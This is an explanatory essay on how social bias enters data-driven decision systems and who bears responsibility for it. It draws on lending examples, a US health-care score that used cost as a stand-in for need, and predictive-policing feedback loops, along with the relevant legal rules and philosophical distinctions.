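# How social bias enters and spreads through data-driven systems, and who is responsible for it

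## What social bias in a data-driven system is, and what it means to be responsible for it

A data-driven system is software that scores, ranks or sorts people according to patterns in the records of earlier cases. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, and universities use them to identify students who may need help. Courts, hospitals, employers and welfare offices use them too. Social bias in such a system is a systematic difference in how it treats or affects social groups, judged against a stated standard. People can agree on the measured difference and still disagree about whether it is wrong, because that depends on the standard.

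The word "responsible" also has several meanings. Someone may be responsible for a harm because they caused it, because they deserve blame for it, because a court can make them pay, or because it is their job to fix it. A different person may be responsible in each sense.

### From old records to a new decision

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) follows an imaginary loan-approval system through each stage of its construction. A team collects records of, say, 1,000 people, listing their income, occupation, debts and number of credit cards. These are the features, the facts a lender will also have about a new applicant. Each record also has a label, the recorded outcome the team wants to predict, which here is whether the person paid back an earlier loan. The team trains the system by adjusting a mathematical function until its outputs for 600 of the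 records match their labels as closely as possible. It uses another 100 records to choose between versions, and the last 300 to test the chosen version on people whose records played no part in building it.

The finished model gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) write this score as an estimate of a conditional probability, P(Y = 1 | V = v), the chance of outcome Y for a person with features v. If Y is default on the loan, a score of 0.3 means an estimated 30 per cent chance of default. To turn scores into decisions, somebody at the bank has to choose a cut-off c and refuse applicants whose score is c or higher. The right cut-off depends on how bad a lost loan is compared with a good customer turned away, and more data will not settle that comparison. A loan officer may then follow the score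 or overrule it.

The lender has labels only for people who received a loan, so it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have paid. It also can't measure creditworthiness itself, so it uses a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for another, such as a credit score. Designers choose some proxies deliberately, while others arise through correlation. Deleting a sensitive column, such as race, therefore almost never solves the problem of bias. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) explains that home zip codes in the United States are correlated with race, so a model with no column for race can still reproduce patterns of racism.

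### How an accurate model can pass on an injustice

Fazelpour and Danks write that algorithmic bias, in its most neutral sense, is systematic deviation from some norm, and that the kind of bias depends on the kind of norm. Statistical bias is systematic deviation from a true value. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is statistically biased, even though no social group is involved. Philosophers disagree about whether calling something a bias should imply criticism. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, defends a neutral account on which a bias is whatever guides a reasoner from incomplete evidence to one conclusion among many, such as the visual system's built-in assumption that light comes from above. Thomas Kelly, whose rival account Johnson discusses, reserves the term for systematic departures from a genuine norm. Kelly's usage is more useful for deciding who is responsible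 for a harm, because it leaves out biases like the assumption about light, for which nobody is responsible.

Lending shows why we need separate names for statistical and social bias. Suppose a bank's records count only loans repaid to other banks. Mitchell and colleagues note that immigrant communities have, at least historically, borrowed more through informal channels. The records therefore understate how reliably members of these communities repay, and a model built on those records will consistently make the same error. This is a statistical bias with social consequences, and better records would correct it.

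Now suppose the records are perfect. For decades, employers in a town kept members of group B out of well-paid work, so B's households have smaller savings than group A's and default on loans more often. A model that predicts more defaults in B is correct. But it also passes on the effects of that exclusion. B's applicants get fewer loans, and so have fewer chances to buy a house or start a business, and the next round of records will show the same gap or a wider one. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data that people later use to train or judge it. Historical bias is inequality that already exists in the world and that accurate data record. Mitchell and colleagues call it societal bias. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) restates their distinction as two gaps: statistical bias is the gap between the world as it is and the data, and societal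 bias is the gap between the world as it should be and the world as it is. Careful measurement can close the first gap but not the second.

A lender can reasonably answer that a loan somebody cannot repay does them no favours, since a default can damage their credit for years. But a refusal does more than report the facts, because the facts about default do not dictate it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the usual set-up allows only two actions, grant or deny, when a lender could also offer a longer term or a lower interest rate, and a person's ability to repay may depend heavily on the terms.

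### Base rates and false positives

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and the model flags the applicants it predicts will default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would default | 120 | 360 |
| Flagged, would repay | 80 | 240 |
| Not flagged, would default | 80 | 40 |
| Not flagged, would repay | 720 | 360 |
| Base rate of default | 200 of 1,000 = 20% | 400 of 1,000 = 40% |
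| False positive rate | 80 of 800 = 10% | 240 of 600 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 80 of 200 = 40% | 40 of 400 = 10% |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system wrongly flags, so its denominator is the people who would repay and not the whole group. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses. (Which error counts as "positive" is a convention. Suresh and Guttag treat repayment as the positive outcome, and for them a reliable applicant whom the lender refuses is a false negative.)

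In both groups, 60 per cent of flagged applicants would default, compared with 10 per cent of the others, so a flag means the same thing in each group. By that standard the model is even-handed. Yet a reliable applicant from B is four times as likely to be flagged as a reliable applicant from A. This follows from B's higher default rate, not from a coding error. The model flags more people in B, and because four in ten flags are mistaken in either group, it also wrongly flags a larger share of B's reliable payers. Mitchell and colleagues review several proofs that, unless the base rates are equal or the predictions perfect, no score can both mean the same thing in every group and make both kinds of error at equal rates across groups. Anyone who calls this model biased or unbiased therefore has to say by which standard.

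### Where bias gets in

*Bias in Computer Systems* (Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, 1996) sorts unfair discrimination by computers into three kinds by source. Pre-existing bias comes from society at large or from the people who design the system, whether or not they are aware of it. Technical bias comes from the system's machinery and formal rules, for example when a small screen hides some of the options. Emergent bias appears in use, typically some time after the design is complete, for example when a system gives written instructions to people who cannot read.

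Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, considers Friedman and Nissenbaum's scheme a good starting point but too coarse for present purposes, and tests it on the smartphone app Street Bump, which detected bumps during car rides and reported them so that officials could direct road repairs. Smartphones were much more common in wealthy neighbourhoods, so the reports favoured wealthy streets. One could call that pre-existing bias (unequal wealth), technical bias (the app needs a certain kind of phone) or emergent bias (the designers misjudged who would use it), and the scheme gives no obvious way to choose.

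Suresh and Guttag divide the ground more finely, by the stage at which the trouble starts. They list seven sources of harm.

1. Historical bias is present when the records are accurate but the world they describe is unjust. In an example from Fazelpour and Danks, racism at a university has held back minority students, and a model of "student success" then gives low scores to the next minority students.
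2. Representation bias arises when the data contain too little of some part of the population. About 45 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, come from the United States and 2.1 per cent from India, and a classifier built on them is worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from India or Pakistan.
3. Measurement bias comes from features or labels that are poor proxies, or poorer for one group than for another. A factory with stricter monitoring will record more errors by its workers even if they work as well as anyone else.
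4. Aggregation bias comes from using one model for groups whose data mean different things. General-purpose tools can misread the Twitter posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago, where words that look aggressive may be a local rapper's lyrics.
5. Learning bias comes from choices in training that widen gaps in accuracy. Engineers who compress a model to save space can make it disproportionately worse on rare kinds of example.
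6. Evaluation bias arises when the test data do not resemble the people or things the system will meet. A developer who checked an image classifier only against ImageNet could easily miss its trouble with Indian weddings.
7. Deployment bias arises when people use a system for something other than the problem it was built to solve. University staff who want to find students with low grades may rely on a score designed to find likely drop-outs, another of Fazelpour and Danks's examples, and so help the wrong students.

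The categories overlap, as Suresh and Guttag admit, but Street Bump fits fairly well under representation bias because the phones sampled rich streets more heavily than poor ones. The categories also help in choosing a remedy. If a model misses heart attacks in women because its training data includes few of them, more records of women should help. More records from the over-monitored factory would not help, because they would contain the same distortion.

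### Four questions about responsibility

Finding the stage at which bias entered does not identify anyone who did wrong. Stinson treats the location of a bias separately from the responsibility for it. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish four senses of responsibility, which they adapt from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: causal (who caused the bias), moral (who is to blame), legal (who is liable) and role-based (whose role requires them to put it right). They rule out blaming the software itself or holding it legally liable, since it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person.

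Porter and colleagues adopt a broad test of causation, under which an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the result. In the loan example, the town's employers meet this test, and so do the developer (the party that builds the system), who chose the label, and the deployer (the party that uses it to make decisions about people), who set the cut-off. With so many contributors, it can be hard to find anyone who is responsible for the whole result, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands.

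Blaming a person for an outcome usually requires two conditions besides their having been a cause of it. The control condition is that they could in practice have chosen otherwise, for example because they were not under duress. The knowledge condition is that they could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Porter and colleagues add that blame is fair only if the person also fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. Stinson grades such failures using the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between recklessness, which is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence, which is being unaware of a risk that one ought to have noticed.

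Legal liability has its own conditions. In negligence, the most common route to liability in common-law countries, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Causation does not seem necessary for every kind of liability, although Porter and colleagues list it as a general condition. They also describe vicarious liability, under which an employer typically answers for an employee's wrongs, and *What's my role?* (2024) accepts that this can happen even when the employer did not help cause the harm.

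Blame and liability are backward-looking forms of responsibility because they concern answering for a past harm. A duty to put things right is forward-looking. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises the question posed by the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI as whose duty it was, or is, to do something. The duty may fall on someone blameless, such as a bank that bought its model in good faith last week but is the only party able to change the cut-off. Theorists of structural injustice argue that such a duty may also exist where nobody is to blame, when many people produce unjust disadvantage while acting within accepted rules.

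Stinson describes a case, involving a simple rule and no trained model, in which these questions have different answers. For the 2020–21 school year, Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order of surname, but could not hire teachers quickly enough, which left the classes at the end of the alphabet without any. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for school to start. The boards' choice of rule and the slow hiring were plainly both causes. The boards had control, since they could have drawn lots instead. Whether they should have foreseen the result is much less clear, and Stinson leaves the case in a grey area. Whether a court would hold them liable is a separate question. But whatever the answers, the boards had to find those children teachers, because nobody else could.

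### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law makes a related distinction between intention and effect. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, in which an employer treats some people less favourably because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer who marked down applicants' scores because of their race would commit disparate treatment, however accurate the scores were.

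Disparate impact does not require intent to discriminate. Under the employment rule described in the US Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employer is liable for a policy that disproportionately harms minorities unless it can show that the policy is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, a worker can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an available alternative that does less harm and meets the same legitimate needs.

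The two ideas can conflict. Giving groups A and B different cut-offs could equalize the false positive rates in the table above, but it would mean treating applicants differently because of their group. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) trace the conflict to two theories of what discrimination law is for: preventing people from being sorted by protected traits (anticlassification) and preventing practices that keep a disadvantaged group down (antisubordination). The dispute continues. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the Federal Trade Commission has stopped bringing disparate impact cases, partly on the ground that they effectively require companies to decide by race. The disparate impact provisions remain in the Civil Rights Act and apply to employers' use of AI, as Burrows (2026), former chair of the federal employment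 discrimination agency, stresses in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*.

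## A US health-care score that used cost to stand for need

The model in the loan example predicted default, which was what the bank wanted to know. In other systems, the label is a proxy for what the user wants to know. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score of this kind, which American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score, even though the score did not use race and predicted its label about equally well for both groups.

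### What the score was for

Health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. Dedicated nurses follow these patients, and doctors keep extra appointments free for them. The programmes are expensive, so health systems and insurers use scores to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

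The large academic hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who saw some background on each patient and considered whether the programme would help.

Ideally, places in the programme would go to the patients who would gain most from it. But that gain is hard to estimate, because it means comparing how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems instead assume that the neediest patients gain most, which leaves developers with the simpler task of predicting need. The vendor used a patient's total medical spending in the following year as the measure of need.

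Obermeyer and colleagues think cost was a reasonable choice on its face. Sicker people receive more care on average. Insurance claims record spending in dollars, whereas no single measurement captures a person's health. The programmes also exist partly to save money. The vendor's choice was also common. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

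The study cites evidence that care management saves money mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, while it increases spending on primary care and help at home. This weakens the argument from savings, because a designer who wanted to save money had a reason to predict avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

### Two patients with the same illnesses

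Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than care for White patients. The gap was $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

Lack of insurance cannot explain this gap, because everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues draw two kinds of explanation from earlier research. Poverty can keep even insured people from seeing a doctor if they have no transport or cannot leave a job or a child. Race can also affect care directly. Some doctors misjudge Black patients' tolerance of pain, and many Black patients distrust the health system, which some studies trace to the revelations about the Tuskegee experiment, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated.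 In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White provider, those who saw a Black provider took up more of the recommended preventive care. Obermeyer and colleagues do not determine how much each cause contributes to the gap.

Two invented patients, Anna, who is White, and Bea, who is Black, both have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and arthritis. Anna sees her specialists and has a planned operation, and her bill is $31,000. Bea works shifts, misses two specialist appointments and puts off the operation. Her bill is $29,199, which is $1,801 less than Anna's, the average gap. If a model predicts both bills to the dollar and the hospital automatically enrols everyone with a predicted bill above $30,000, Anna gets a nurse and Bea does not, although Bea is just as ill and has had less treatment. Bea will qualify only when she becomes sick enough to add more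 than $801 to her bill. More accurate cost predictions would not help her, because the model already predicts her bill correctly.

The same reasoning works in general. Let f(h) be the average yearly cost of White patients with h illnesses, and suppose that f rises with h. Black patients with h illnesses cost f(h) − d, where d is greater than zero. If the model predicts cost perfectly, White patients with predicted cost c have h_W illnesses, where f(h_W) = c. Black patients with the same prediction have h_B illnesses, where f(h_B) − d = c, so f(h_B) = c + d. Since f rises with h, h_B must be greater than h_W, which means the Black patients have more illnesses than White patients with the same prediction.

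### Accurate on cost, unequal on health

Unlike most outsiders, the researchers could see the score's inputs and outputs, the outcome its builders had trained it to predict, and the patients' medical records. Their main sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all in primary care at the hospital between 2013 and 2015. The vendor's model used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs.

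They asked whether patients with the same score R had the same average outcome Y whatever their race, a property called calibration:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have roughly similar health-care costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. If anything, the model slightly underestimated Black patients' costs.

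The equation did not hold when Y was health. At the 97th percentile, where automatic enrolment began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher than White patients with the same score, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier clinical research, the authors calculate that these gaps imply differences in mortality of 7.6 per cent and 30 per cent respectively.

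These results rule out two common explanations for the bias. If the training data had contained too few Black patients, one would expect the model to predict their costs badly, but it did not, even though they were a minority of the sample. The model also did not use race as an input. In Suresh and Guttag's scheme, this is measurement bias that stems from historical bias. The dollar amounts were correct, but they measured the care people received, which was a poorer guide to need for Black patients than for white patients.

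An audit of enrolment by race would have missed the shortfall in places for Black patients unless it also accounted for illness. Black patients made up 11.9 per cent of the sample and 19.2 per cent of the people enrolled, so they appeared to have more than their share of places. But they were also much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses, compared with 1.2 for White patients.

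To estimate the size of the bias, the researchers ran a simulation that swapped the healthiest White patients above the enrolment line for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This is the study's best-known result, but it does not forecast what a repaired score would do. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year in question, which a real model would have to predict. It also swapped in only Black patients, leaving out any sick White patients below the line.

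### Three labels compared

In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, without race as an input. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict. The researchers then examined the 3 per cent of patients in the remaining third whom each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
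|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The group selected by the model trained on chronic conditions had almost twice the proportion of Black patients as the group selected by the cost model. Its patients accounted for less of total spending but nearly as much of the avoidable spending. A hospital that mainly wanted to prevent expensive emergencies would have lost very little by predicting illness instead of total cost, and would have done better still by predicting avoidable cost.

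The hospital's doctors had a say in who enrolled, but they did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. If the hospital had filled its places at random within each band of scores, keeping the actual enrolment rate for each band, the share would have been 18.3 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

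### The vendor's response

Obermeyer and colleagues first contacted the vendor after finishing their analysis. The vendor then repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and got the same result, so the problem was not limited to one hospital. By one measure of the gap, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

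The researchers and the vendor then tried a new label, an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. They kept the patients, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions.

That result shows that the fix works on stored data, but not that patients got different care. The authors describe an unpaid collaboration with the vendor "with the goal of" including the improvements in a future version, which does not show that the vendor released them. Later summaries can blur this difference. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the researchers later developed a corrected algorithm that was much fairer and more accurate, without saying whether any hospital used it. Independent evidence of a change in practice would have to come from hospitals that had switched, by comparing how ill their Black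 and White patients were at enrolment before and after the switch.

### What later work adds

Illness is a better label than cost, but it can go wrong in a similar way. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that medical records understate some illnesses because poor care and barriers to access leave them undiagnosed, and that arrest records have a comparable fault as a measure of crime. Undiagnosed diseases are missing from a count of chronic conditions, so a model trained on that count could still underestimate the needs of people who seldom see a doctor. The 84 per cent figure would not reveal this, because the vendor measured the gap with the same kind of count.

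Cost is a suitable label for some purposes. In discussing actuarial models, *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) accepts that spending forecasts can inform an insurer's prices and reserves, but objects to using them alone to find people who would benefit from more care. A model that is sound for financial planning can therefore be unfair when used to select patients, even if it is just as accurate.

Some researchers now build the choice of outcome into their methods. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), a patient's outcome can have two parts, the number of active chronic illnesses in the next year and the cost of care. One formula scores an algorithm's accuracy, for example by counting an error whenever it enrols a healthy person or leaves out a very sick one, and another scores its fairness, so analysts can study the trade-off between the two.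 Somebody still has to choose which outcome the formulas use, and the cost score's designers made that choice wrongly. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, argue that researchers have made only limited efforts to deal with bias at an earlier stage, in the data, and propose a metric called AEquity for doing so.

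Proxies can also cause problems as inputs to a model. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tests language models that judge how urgently emergency patients need care. It uses 32 facts that should not directly affect that judgment, such as a patient's type of insurance. A developer could remove such an input if it were misleading, but removing inputs from the cost score would not have stopped it from predicting cost instead of need.

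### Who could have acted

The vendor had the most control because it chose the label, and its own replication showed that it had the data to check that choice. Whether it deserves blame depends on what it should have known. Researchers had understood for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs, so anyone who knew that research could have foreseen the problem. In the vendor's defence, the whole industry predicted cost and measured accuracy by cost, so the vendor met the standard of care if that standard is what competent firms normally do. But a common practice can be careless, and a company selling a tool to identify sick patients could fairly be expected to check whether the tool did so. Nothing in the study suggests that the vendor knew of the gap and ignored it, so negligence is a more plausible charge than recklessness.

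The hospitals could not change the vendor's label, but they knew what the programme was for and held the medical records that exposed the problem. They could also have worked around the label by changing which patients they picked within each band, as in the simulation that gave 26.9 per cent. This left the vendor's score in place but needed a second model to predict illness. Insurers had diagnosis codes in their claims, so those that also had data on race could have made the same comparison.

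*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests why nobody stepped in. Data scientists may not have realised how much unequal access to care would distort a cost label, compliance staff may not have known how to audit for that distortion, and doctors may not have known that a low score could reflect poor treatment in the past. This is conjecture, but it fits the enrolment figures, because doctors who understood the fault would presumably have corrected more of it.

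### The federal rule on decision tools

The US government adopted a rule aimed at such tools in 2024, five years after the study. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools" in section 92.210 of its regulations. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that the term covers paper flowcharts as well as software, including tools that determine eligibility for certain care. It would very probably cover a score used for care management.

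Paragraph (a) of the rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, forbids discrimination through the use of such tools. Paragraph (b) requires organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools, as the *ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet* explains. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, organisations had 300 days from 5 July 2024, or until 1 May 2025, to meet the last two duties.

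The rule fits the cost score awkwardly. The duty to identify a tool depends on its inputs, but this score's fault was in its label. The score left out race but used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to identify it for reasons unrelated to the problem. A hospital would not have to identify a similar score that left out age, sex and every other listed trait, however badly its label measured need. The duties also apply only to those who run federally funded health programmes, which includes most hospitals but not companies that only sell them software.

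Section 92.210 has survived one court challenge to the wider rule. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. HHS did not list Section 92.210 among the affected provisions in its Federal Register notice (2026), and it confirmed there that the rest of the rule remains in force. HHS also said it would keep enforcing the rule's protections against race discrimination.

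A second change, which may matter more, came on 23 July 2026, when HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars race discrimination in federally funded programmes. HHS will now treat a statistical disparity only as evidence, alongside other evidence, of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, notes that the change applies only to Title VI, so it does not repeal section 92.210. But section 1557's ban on race discrimination is based on Title VI, so a hospital could now argue that paragraph (a), too, forbids only intentional discrimination. If that argument succeeded, a patient in Bea's position would have to show that somebody meant to disadvantage her, and nothing in the history of the cost score suggests that anybody did.

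## Arrest records in American crime forecasts and risk scores

Arrest records are harder to interpret than the bills behind the health-care score, which accurately recorded spending. Arrests depend on what the police did as well as on what the arrested person did. American police have used records of arrests and reported crimes to forecast where crime will happen, and courts have used scores that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again.

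### What an arrest record measures

An offence leads to an arrest only if somebody notices it, the police learn of it, and an officer finds a suspect and decides to make the arrest. Most offences do not lead to an arrest. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites a study of US crime surveys from 1973 to 2005, in which victims had told the police about only 40 per cent of non-lethal violent incidents and 32 per cent of property crimes. Police solved 19.4 per cent of the property crimes they knew about in 2015, according to FBI figures quoted in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017). Together, these figures suggest that police solve about 6 in every 100 property crimes, but this is a rough estimate because the figures come from different years.

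Police strategy affects which offences end in arrest. In the 1990s the New York police began to concentrate on minor public offences, and they moved their enforcement of marijuana laws from the transit system and lower Manhattan towards public housing in Brooklyn and Queens. Arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, although marijuana use is very unlikely to have risen as much. The highest share of these arrests was in mainly Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

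Police conduct can also keep crimes from being recorded. After officers in Milwaukee beat a man named Frank Jude, residents of minority neighbourhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer emergency calls than they otherwise would have. Police records can overstate crime where officers patrol heavily and understate it where people have stopped calling them, and both may happen in the same neighbourhood.

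### The Oakland simulation

The company PredPol, founded in 2012, sold software that divided a city into squares of 500 by 500 feet and marked those with the highest predicted crime for officers to patrol on each shift. Its founders published the formula, which they adapted from models of earthquake aftershocks:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λₙ(t) is the predicted crime rate in square n at time t, and μₙ is the square's usual rate. The sum runs over earlier crimes in the square, at times tᵢ. The number θ sets how much each crime raises the prediction, and ω sets how quickly that effect fades. The formula contains no personal information, so the company described the system as race-neutral.

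Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested what this formula would do with biased records. They chose drug crime in Oakland, California, because a national health survey measured drug use without relying on police data. They combined the survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents whose characteristics matched the city's real population, to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland.

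Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and the streets around International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and on low incomes. These two areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. When Lum and Isaac applied the formula to police records for 2011, it mostly selected areas already over-represented in those records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, even though estimated drug use was roughly equal across racial groups.

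This first simulation assumed that extra patrols would not lead to more recorded crime. In another, Lum and Isaac added 20 per cent to the crimes observed wherever the formula directed police, and fed the additional crimes back into it. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and other areas widened steadily.

PredPol reasonably objected, in Mic's article *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it avoided forecasting drug crime because officers could enforce drug laws selectively. Lum answered in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), that the study used drug crime because it was the offence for which independent data existed, and that reports from the public also vary between neighbourhoods. Both points seem right. Burglary records probably depend less on where officers choose to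 look, since victims usually make the report, but they still depend on whether victims trust the police enough to call. The Oakland study shows what the formula does with badly skewed records, but it does not show what PredPol did in any real city.

Critics also pointed out that people do not always use drugs at home, so estimates based on residence could be misleading. Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing. The second simulation does not depend on this point, because extra discoveries would distort the records even if they had initially been accurate.

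### The feedback loop as an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains this loop with a simple model. One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every recorded incident in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, while crimes in the other district go unrecorded.

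Suppose that crime is equally common in both districts, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, perhaps because earlier officers spent more time in A. Let N be the number of balls and x the red share. The next discovery will be in A with probability x and in B with probability 1 − x, so the expected red share after that discovery is

x × (xN + 1)/(N + 1) + (1 − x) × xN/(N + 1) = (xN + x)/(N + 1) = x

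The expected share stays at 60 per cent however long the officer patrols. In any single run the share varies at first, then settles, usually within about ten percentage points of 60. The true crime rate affects how quickly the urn fills but not where the share settles, so the officer never learns that the two districts are alike.

Now suppose that a patrol finds crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent of the time in B. If patrols matched crime, A would get about 48 per cent of them. Starting from the same 60/40 split, the probability that the next discovery comes from A is

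(0.6 × 0.10) / (0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.11) = 0.577

This is below A's current share of 0.6, so A's share tends to fall. The same is true at every share between 0 and 1, so the fall does not stop at 48 per cent. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer will patrol only B.

In this example the patrols rightly move towards the district with more crime, even though it started with fewer records, but they go much too far. The drift can also be extremely slow. Without random variation, the two districts draw level after about 7,000 discoveries, but B does not reach 90 per cent until after more than a hundred trillion. When crime rates are this close, a real city is more likely to keep its original split than to abandon one district.

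Larger differences in crime speed up the drift, and so does discarding old records, because each new record then counts for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in two parts of Oakland with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each record a 1 per cent chance of expiring each day. Over 1,000 days, the patrols converged on the first area, although it had only 56.7 per cent of the two areas' drug incidents.

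The proposed correction discounts discoveries from places that officers visit often. If officers spend 90 per cent of their days in A, the force discards 90 per cent of the discoveries it makes there and 10 per cent of those it makes in B. Writing λ_A and λ_B for the probability that a patrol finds crime in each district, the daily chances of adding a ball become:

- Red: x × λ_A × (1 − x)
- Black: (1 − x) × λ_B × x

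Both expressions contain x(1 − x), so their ratio is λ_A to λ_B, whatever the current share. The urn now settles at the true ratio of crime in the two districts. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

A police force could filter its records in this way without seeing or changing the vendor's code. In simulations with PredPol's formula, each area's share of patrols varied widely from run to run without the filter, but fluctuated around the right proportion with it. The filter should apply only to crimes that officers discover, because residents can report crimes regardless of where officers patrol. Adding residents' reports to the model without the filter reduced the error but did not remove it.

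The correction assumes that patrols are equally good at finding crime in both districts and that residents of both are equally likely to report it. Evidence from New York and Milwaukee gives reason to doubt this. If officers arrest people in A for conduct they would ignore in B, adjusting for how often they visit each district will not fix the records.

### What happened when police used the forecasts

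The main experimental evidence comes from Los Angeles. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses data from a randomised trial in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, an algorithm and a human analyst each mapped 20 small areas where they forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Officers received one of the two maps at random, without knowing whether the algorithm or the analyst had produced it.

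The researchers found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days, either across the divisions or inside the marked areas. Total arrests across the divisions did not rise on algorithm days, but arrests inside the marked areas roughly doubled, which the researchers attribute to there being more crime in the areas the algorithm chose. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9 to 8.5 per cent in the third, Foothill.

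This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make the racial pattern of arrests much worse than the analysts' maps did. It does not show whether the existing pattern was fair, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. If the analysts were already sending officers to the wrong places, an equally biased algorithm would have produced a similar pattern of arrests. The data also left out stops and searches that did not end in arrest. The researchers warn that the result might not hold for forecasts of offences where officers have more discretion, which would include the drug crimes in the Oakland study.

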